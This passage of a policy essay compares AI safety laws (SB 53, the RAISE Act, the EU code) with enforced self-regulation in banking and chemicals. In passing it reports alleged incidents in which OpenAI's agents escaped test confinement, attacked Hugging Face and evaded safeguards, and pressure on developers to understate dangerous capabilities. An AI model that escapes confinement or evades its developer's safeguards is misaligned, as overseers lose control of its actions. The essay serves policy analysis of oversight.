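Ten years later, *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) made enforced self-regulation one part of a larger system. It arranged an agency's sanctions in a pyramid, with the harshest at the top because the agency should use them least often. The agency would begin with persuasion and move up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal prosecution to taking away the company's licence. It would follow what game theorists call a tit-for-tat strategy, moving up a step when the company resisted and back down when it cooperated.

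A second ladder ranks methods of regulation, with voluntary self-regulation at the bottom, enforced self-regulation in the middle and detailed government rules higher up. A company that abuses the freedom to write its own rules can therefore lose that freedom.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected an agency with very tough sanctions to need them less often, because companies would give in sooner. But an agency whose only weapon is to close a company will rarely dare to use it, and the company will know that. If an agency can impose only small fines, a rich company can treat them as a business expense. Sanctions between these extremes give the agency a threat it might carry out.

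Whether the state enforces the rules also depends on politics. By 1982, early in the Reagan administration, enforcement actions under the US Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they were 30% above that peak by 1984. A government that dislikes regulation can thus quickly make the threat of enforcement less believable without changing the law.

The book's other addition deals with capture, a particular risk for an agency that cooperates with the same company for years and forgives its lapses. Under what Ayres and Braithwaite call tripartism, a public interest group joins the agency and the company as a third party. The group sees everything the agency sees, takes part in the negotiations and has the same right to go to court. If the agency becomes too lenient, the group can bring the case itself, so the company gains less by winning over officials.

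The company may then try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete to replace it, so a group that became too lenient could lose its place. In AI, some of the regulator's information might also be dangerous to share, such as a test showing how a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A group could probably see such results under security rules, but it would then struggle to explain to the public why it objected to a release.

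### What the AI laws keep and what they leave out

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all build on documents that developers write themselves. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that it intended to sign the code, and that the code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a rough consensus between governments and companies, with continuing disagreements over definitions and scope.

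| | Braithwaite's model | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The company | The company | The company | The company, within an outline that the code provides |
| Who approves them? | A public agency, after public comment | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody approves each company's framework, but the EU's AI Office receives it |
| Who checks? | A compliance group inside the company, which the agency audits | Mainly the company, which sends the state incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Mainly the company, which sends incident reports to the state | The company and, in many cases, outside evaluators; the AI Office can demand information and test models |
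| Who must report overrides? | The compliance director, on pain of prosecution | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What is the penalty? | Fines or prison, at levels the legislature sets | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws keep the first and last steps of Braithwaite's process, in which the company writes a framework and the state can punish it for breaking its own promises. The laws leave out public comment on the draft, approval by an agency, the independent compliance group, the audit of that group and the duty to report overrides. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers, but each employee must still decide whether to take the risk of reporting.

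California's law, SB 53, has more in common with an American rule on oil spills that Braithwaite described. Oil companies had to write a plan for preventing spills, and the government could fine them for not following it, but officials read the plan only if oil was spilled. However, a professional engineer had to certify that each plan followed good engineering practice. SB 53 requires no such certification. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models, but the final law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

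SB 53 also sets almost no minimum for a framework to meet. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers must disclose whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply by faithfully following a weak framework, and would take on more legal risk if it promised more. Under Braithwaite's model, the agency would send the weak framework back.

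The EU goes further. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission then judged the whole code adequate. This is a kind of public comment and approval, but only for the outline, not for what each company writes within it. The fines are also far larger. If Anthropic earned revenue for a full year at the rate of its third quarter of 2026, a fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, or two thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

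### SB 53 in practice

Most of SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their frameworks and tell California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, about catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks or about a company's compliance with its framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or injury.

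The public sees little of this reporting. As *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office publishes only an anonymised annual summary. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. A campaign group therefore lacks both the information and the right to go to court that tripartism would give it.

A Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. By November, California still had to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The study also calls for more capacity to evaluate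 models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Its contributors know the field well, but several have since moved to the organisations concerned, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services itself. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so California's choices may spread.

The first public test came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied, and no penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed. An agency with the power to approve OpenAI's framework could have made the company clarify the ambiguous wording in it before releasing any model under it.

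California has taken OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face attack, but under older, more general laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each proven violation of the competition law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Under Braithwaite's model, breaking an approved policy would be an offence in itself, and the state would not need to show that anyone had been misled. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every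 major AI lab has identified, and that it had worked constructively with the attorney general.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. SB 53 may not have required it to report some of the others. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes injury or major property damage, although a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards can be reportable separately. A compliance director with a duty to report overrides might have told the state more, but only about dangers the company had noticed. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

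New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Evidence of what happens when companies write their own rules for years under an agency's supervision therefore has to come from older industries, starting with banks that build their own risk models.

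## Evidence from finance: banks' own risk models and risk officers

Since 2007 many large banks have used their own models to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks tend to want less of it than is good for everyone else, partly because governments insure deposits and often rescue failing banks, so regulators set a minimum.

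The Basel Committee, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on international banking standards that each country writes into its own rules. Under its 1988 standard, a loan to a risky company required as much capital as a loan to a safe one, although the risky company paid more interest. The next standard, Basel II, tried to remove this incentive to make riskier loans by letting a bank use its own estimates of risk if a supervisor had approved the model behind them.

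### How a bank gets its model approved

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany. A bank sent the supervisor a plan for moving its loans to the new method one portfolio at a time, usually within five years. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years. Supervisors examined the model and withheld approval until they were satisfied. After that, the bank had to check the model every year and correct it if the predictions did not match actual defaults. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

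This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, with the bank's model in place of a company's written rules. But the public does not comment on the model, and no compliance director has to report overrides to the supervisor.

The most important estimate is the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to 1,000 similar companies and must hold €48 million in capital if it estimates this chance at 0.38%, the median in the German data. The other rows of the table use Behn and colleagues' calculation that raising the estimate by 22% increases required capital by 12.5%, and raising it by 29% increases required capital by 17.5%.

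| Estimated chance of default | Expected defaults per year | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3.8 | €48.0 million |
| 0.46% | 4.6 | €54.0 million |
| 0.49% | 4.9 | €56.4 million |

If the true figure is 0.46% and the bank reports 0.38%, it saves €6 million of capital, enough to support another €125 million of the same loans. The supervisor will struggle to notice, because the two estimates differ by less than one default a year. Even if defaults were independent, the supervisor would need about fifteen years of records for an even chance of rejecting the lower estimate at the usual 5% significance level. Defaults tend to cluster, which makes the test harder still.

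### How accurate the banks' estimates were

German supervisors approved banks' risk models gradually, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year under different rules. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but the estimate affected the capital requirement only at the bank with an approved model. Behn and colleagues found that estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't.

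The loans with lower default estimates had similar or higher losses and interest rates, which suggests that the banks charged for risk that their models left out. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

Estimates for existing loans hardly changed when a portfolio moved to the new method, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their numbers once they had approval. The problem was worst in new lending. In 2009, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. This can happen without fraud, for example if a loan officer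 leaves doubts about a borrower's management out of the estimate.

The gap was wider where banks had more discretion over their models. It was narrower for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, which supervisors could compare with the bank's own estimate, but only 0.1% of the companies had one.

American data allow a more direct comparison, because banks often share large loans and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk to regulators. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared fifteen banks' estimates for 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower, by as much as one percentage point. That is enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted size, and so its required capital, by about a third.

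Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself at different times, so it probably doesn't arise just because bold banks hold less capital and honestly see less danger. The estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, so they seem to have been less informative as well as lower.

Some differences in banks' risk estimates are honest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link disagreement between banks to differences in models and access to private information as well as to incentives. Federal Reserve research on nine banks found large differences in their default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently above or consistently below the median.

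Trading losses provide a quicker test than loans. A bank reports its "value at risk", a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and supervisors count how often it does. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk 1.17 more times in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 times per quarter.

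Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test another explanation, that some banks had poor models and lost capital in the same crisis that exposed the models' flaws. A bank with five or more breaches in a year moved into a stricter category and faced extra compliance costs, so it had less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to differ that sharply between banks with four breaches and banks with five. The link between low equity and breaches was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when a supervisor most needs accurate reports.

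The penalty for breaches was weak. Required capital was three times the reported value at risk, and frequent breaches could raise the multiplier only to four. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports 70 when its true value at risk is 100 will have about thirteen breaches a year and receive the highest multiplier. It will then need 280 of capital, while an honest bank with the same risk needs 300. The supervisor could still step in by other means, but under the formula alone the bank would benefit from under-reporting even at the highest multiplier. Plosser and Santos note that the rules specified no penalty for loan models.

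### A floor under the models

Regulators responded by limiting how much difference a model can make. Under Basel III, the risk-weighted total that a bank calculates with its models may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard method. In the example above, the standard method gives a company loan its full weight, so the 8% minimum would require €80 million of capital and the floor is €58 million. All three figures in the table are below that, so the bank gains nothing by reporting 0.38% instead of 0.46%. But a bank whose loans really are that safe can't hold less capital either, which brings back some of the crudeness that Basel II was supposed to remove.

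The United States already makes its largest banks calculate capital with both their own models and a standardized method, then use the stricter result, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. In March 2026 regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk altogether, as the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. But the proposals would still allow internal models for trading, without the floor that the EU and Britain apply, and the whole package should lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by 4.8%, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) describes calls for European regulators to relax their rules too.

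Reform has also been slow. The American rules were still proposals in July (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026) and contained no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). AI developers release several generations of models in the time bank regulators take to revise one standard.

### Whether strong risk officers made banks safer

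A regulator can also try to strengthen the people inside a bank who argue against risk, which is closer to collibration. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether such people make a difference. It built an index for 72 American bank holding companies, which together owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Most of the index concerns the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest concerns the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether any independent member had worked in finance.

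Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had falls about 11% smaller in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, when a bank's score rose by the same amount, its falls were 13% smaller the following year. The average fall was 4.7%, so this is a useful reduction of about 0.6 percentage points, but a bank with a strong risk officer could still have large falls.

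It is hard to tell whether strong risk officers make a bank cautious or cautious banks appoint them. Some of the evidence points to the bank's culture. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and they did not improve it more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any culture that stays the same, but alarmed managers may cut a bank's risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes of attitude could not explain the whole result. They believe that both explanations matter and are very difficult to separate.

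A law would impose strong risk officers on banks that would not have chosen them, and the effect at those banks could well be smaller. Banks can also appoint a risk officer without giving them much influence. The share of the banks studied with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, the year of the crisis, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the annual records. An AI company required by law to appoint a head of safety may likewise give that person little influence.

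### The investment banks that volunteered for supervision

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, offered to let large investment banks calculate capital with their own models if they accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. That included parts that no agency had regulated before. The banks had another reason to accept, because the EU threatened to restrict groups that had no such supervisor at home. The SEC directly supervised Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. About thirteen people monitored the five firms and another seven inspected them.

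Bear Stearns ran short of cash within a week in March 2008, and JP Morgan bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that SEC staff had known about many of the firm's weaknesses. The firm held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed. Its risk managers were understaffed, at times lacked expertise in those securities, and worked so closely with the traders that their independence was doubtful. SEC staff did not press the firm hard to fix these problems.

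The SEC had also approved four of the five firms before it finished inspecting them. Its staff then let the firms' internal auditors do risk-control work that the rules assigned to external auditors, who also have conflicts of interest. The Inspector General did not try to determine whether any of these failures caused the collapse.

In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), its chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", blaming the firms' freedom to leave and the SEC's lack of legal authority over them. Both weakened the programme, but they do not fully explain why the staff did so little with what they knew. The firms valued their lower capital requirements, so the SEC had some leverage in threatening to withdraw them.

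Cox ended the programme in September 2008. By then Lehman had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two firms were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The White House's voluntary AI accord has the same weakness, and companies would not even lose a benefit by leaving it.

### FINRA and a similar body for AI

Brokers cannot opt out of supervision in this way. Almost every American brokerage firm must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the SEC oversees. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects the firms, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The SEC must approve major rules, and most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry. Members' fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should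 Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes this system and proposes a version for AI developers.

FINRA's record is mixed. Its predecessor, whose frequent inspections in the 1960s had impressed Braithwaite, was responsible for the Nasdaq stock market when a scandal broke there in 1994. Dealers who were supposed to compete with one another had been avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept a wide gap between what they paid for shares and what they charged, at their customers' expense. The SEC responded by requiring seats for the public on the governing board. FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Congress separately introduced rewards for people who report financial crimes.

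Thomas writes that the SEC has repeatedly judged the advantages of this model to outweigh the danger of capture. The SEC has a stake in this judgment, because without FINRA it would have to fund and staff the work itself. Thomas gives no figures on how much misconduct FINRA prevents, so the model's long survival is better evidence that it is practical than that it protects investors well.

Under the AI proposal, Congress would create a new agency and make every developer above a certain size join a supervised industry body. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing association that includes every major American developer except xAI, would become that body. Each company would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a threshold on a test for biological dangers, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. The body could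 suspend a model released without those tests, and the agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

Compulsory membership is the best part of this plan. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals had made no such promise, and a shared rule would remove that excuse. The law could also protect the companies from antitrust claims when they agree on safety standards.

The small number of AI companies is a bigger problem. FINRA can expel one broker out of thousands and its customers will find another. Thomas expects about a dozen AI members, and barring one could disrupt millions of users and much of the economy, so the companies may not believe a threat of expulsion. Rivals on the board would have some reason to expose each other's shortcuts, but they would also all benefit from rules that cost little to follow, much as the Nasdaq dealers all benefited from wide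 price gaps. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands, and he would add independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. But the SEC had only five investment banks to watch and did not intervene at Bear Stearns.

Thomas would also let minor rule changes, including updates to tests, take effect immediately, though the agency could later suspend them. This would help the rules keep up with the technology. But a small change to a test can decide whether a model passes, so the industry could make some of its most important decisions through the faster procedure. In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, Thomas acknowledges that many details of the plan are unspecified.

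### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers resemble banks in the ways that made under-reporting possible. Their systems are too complex for an outsider to check quickly, and the developers know far more about those systems than any supervisor does. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, and a bank short of capital is under similar pressure to declare its loans safe. The bank studies suggest that a regulator should trust a developer's tests least when the developer is short of money or has fallen behind a rival.

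But researchers caught the banks because loans default and traders lose money. Begley and colleagues used records covering roughly 31,000 trading days. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no evidence of the mistake until somebody tries. Less serious events are easier to count. For instance, a regulator could ask developers to predict how often their agents will break out of a test environment, then compare the predictions with what happens.

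Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score as a substitute for banking's risk weights. The score is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for how many systems and people it can affect. A higher score would require stronger safeguards, such as isolation from networks or independent audits. Mehta points out that Basel's risk weights are estimates too, but supervisors can compare those with later losses.

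The score is also sensitive to errors about confinement. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy factor of 0.9 and a reach of 0.01 scores 0.9. If it escapes and its reach rises to 0.5, it scores 45. OpenAI's agents escaped confinement before they attacked Hugging Face, so a score based on the planned confinement would have been far too low. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models, which would reduce this error but not remove it.

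American regulators also keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, while the outside evaluators now working at Anthropic are there because the company invited them. Permanent examiners did not prevent the under-reporting that Plosser and Santos found, but they give supervisors a chance to ask questions before a loss occurs.

Some of these methods could work for AI even without records of losses. A regulator could have several developers test the same model and see whether one of them consistently finds less danger than the others, much as Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers. It could also require the same minimum security and outside testing for every model above a certain training cost, whatever the developer's own tests found. Some harmless models would then face unnecessary requirements, as banks with safe loans do under the 72.5% rule.

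## Evidence from chemicals: industry codes, mandatory planning and plant safety

Since 1987, the US government has required factories to report their releases of more than 200 toxic chemicals. Researchers can therefore compare what chemical companies promised with what their plants released, much as they compared banks' risk estimates with later defaults.

Chemical plants have worked under an industry code, under state laws that require them to write plans, and under federal rules that require them to analyse hazards and act on the results. Government is more involved in each than in the one before. All three largely let the company choose its safeguards, as California's SB 53 does with an AI developer's safety framework.

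### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a code that all its members must follow.

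*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code with more than 100 management practices and no targets. It required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that ignored the code but had never done so, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

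King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Members were dirtier than similar companies when the code began and improved more slowly afterwards.

The second result is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left, so this test had little data to draw on. They were cautious about claiming that the code made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress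 while falling behind companies outside the code.

A company with a pollution problem may also join because it needs help, in which case its slow progress is weak evidence about the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose local pressure on a plant in New Jersey makes its owner more likely to join. The owner's plant in Louisiana then comes under the code too, for a reason that has nothing to do with Louisiana. The method works only if cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another.

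They found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by about four years. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and mostly found no average effect, with increases of 7 to 9% in a few versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that the code reduced pollution on average.

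King and Lenox suggest that membership might even do harm, because when every member can point to the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell which companies are trying, and the careless ones face less pressure. The code seems to have protected reputations, though. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry created the code. An AI developer that signs the same voluntary accord as its rivals may gain similar protection.

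### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they examined 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction.

This estimate looks too large. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the work, reports 1.59 accidents a year per 100 members' plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. Members' plants may be more dangerous, and the analysis is meant to allow for that. But it implies that without the code members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at other companies. The result was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.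 The safer figure to use comes from a simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar ones outside the code and gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a drop of about 29%.

Even this benefit may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. Either the code helped mainly in its early years, or companies outside it caught up.

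Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say their two studies reached conflicting results because preventing accidents costs a company less than reducing pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers and raises its insurance and legal bills, and managers can often reduce the risk just by being more attentive. The code encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the reports and face their peers at quarterly meetings. Reducing pollution usually takes expensive new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a company gained little by releasing less of them. An industry code for AI might likewise do more to prevent service failures, which drive away a developer's customers, than to prevent harm to third parties.

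### What outside certification added

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group tested the members' openness by telephoning 192 plants with nine questions about policies that the code required them to publish. Only about one plant in ten answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. But Li and colleagues report that when the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

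The industry answered its academic critics by pointing to reforms. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005, every member also had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that the change had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. The first is less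 likely to have missed one, because plants report their emissions every year.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors were certifying management practices. A company can have an orderly system for managing its pollution and still release as much as before. An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor may matter too. An AI law that requires an outside audit without specifying what the auditor must test could produce the same result.

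### Laws that make companies plan

In the early 1990s, fourteen states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals. A plant in Massachusetts, for example, must study how it uses these chemicals and write a plan for using less, but does not have to carry out the plan.

Such a law could work because looking for improvements costs money, as Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. Suppose a different solvent would save a plant a little money each year, but an engineer would need weeks to discover this. The manager may reasonably decide not to look. If the law requires the search anyway, the plant will probably use what the engineer finds, because the search has already been paid for and the change saves money.

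Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants.

That figure counts pounds regardless of toxicity, so a plant could reach it by cutting its least toxic chemicals. The records can also overstate reductions. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a listed chemical must report its releases, but if it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds it can stop reporting, and its recorded releases fall to zero. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) reports that this effect could account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. The laws probably did reduce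 pollution, but by less than the recorded decline.

It is also unclear how long such gains last. Some specialists at a conference that Coglianese and Nash organised expected the largest effects to come late, because information takes time to reach the engineers who design the next product. But a plant that has already made its cheap improvements will find fewer in its next plan. Many of the specialists doubted that planning alone would lead a company to make large investments.

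The project that Stavins and Miller led also concluded that a planning law is likely to be cheaper than other regulation when companies differ widely, the risk is uncertain and hard to measure, and an agency would need a great deal of information to write its own rules. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions. But a factory saves money by using less solvent, whereas an AI developer's plan may call for delaying a launch, which could lose it money. A law that required developers to write a plan but not to follow it would have the least effect on such recommendations.

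### Process safety rules and the Texas City explosion

Two federal rules require plants to act on the hazards they find. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration introduced Process Safety Management in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed with the Risk Management Program to protect people living nearby. The EPA's programme covers roughly 12,000 sites, according to Minovi's *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (2026).

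A plant with a large tank of chlorine, for instance, must first estimate how far a leak could spread. A team that includes at least one worker who knows the process then analyzes the hazards, going through the equipment piece by piece and asking what would happen if a valve stuck or a gauge gave a false reading. Managers must deal with the team's recommendations and record how. They must also write operating procedures, train staff and maintain the equipment. The plant repeats the analysis at least every five years and audits its own compliance at least every three. It sends the EPA a risk management plan but can operate without the agency's prior approval, which Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would require.

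These rules are harder to evaluate than the state planning laws because they apply nationwide, leaving few similar plants without them for comparison. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 workers, shows one way they can fail. Both rules covered the refinery, but workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent and ignited.

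The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that staff had recorded safety requirements as met when they were not. Researchers call this ritualism, which means following compliance procedures without pursuing their purpose. Managers also took reassurance from the refinery's low rate of personal injuries, but that rate mostly reflects falls and cuts and is a poor indicator of explosion risk.

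Some audits and surveys had found serious problems at Texas City, but managers did too little about them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran recount that the Board blamed cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure for production from BP's senior executives. A duty to report overrides, like the one Braithwaite proposed, might have brought the known problems to an agency's attention, but it would not have uncovered hazards that false paperwork had hidden.

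Workers may know about those hazards but keep quiet. A few weeks before the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, about 46% of the rig owner's crew who answered a safety survey thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

### The 2024 rule and its likely repeal

In 2024 the EPA strengthened the Risk Management Program in ways that come close to collibration. According to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, a plant that had reported an accident would have to hire an outside auditor and investigate the root cause. Workers at the most hazardous plants would be able to refuse a task that could reasonably lead to a catastrophic release, and a qualified operator in charge of a unit could shut it down. These powers resemble those of Swedish safety delegates, except that no inspector has to confirm the decision.

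Companies had until May 2027 to comply with most of these duties. In May 2024 several trade groups challenged the rule in court. The National Association of Chemical Distributors' *Petition for Review* (2024) lists the American Chemistry Council among them, although the council already required its members to have outside auditors.

After the change of administration, the EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule. In February 2026 it published a proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, that would change several of the rule's provisions. The agency may abolish the requirement for outside audits, or keep it only for plants with two accidents in five years and perhaps end it later. The proposal would also roll back the employee participation provisions, as Mills and Brogdon (2026) explain in *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*.

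In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). None seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2024 rule is still law. But its main duties may disappear before any plant has to comply with them.

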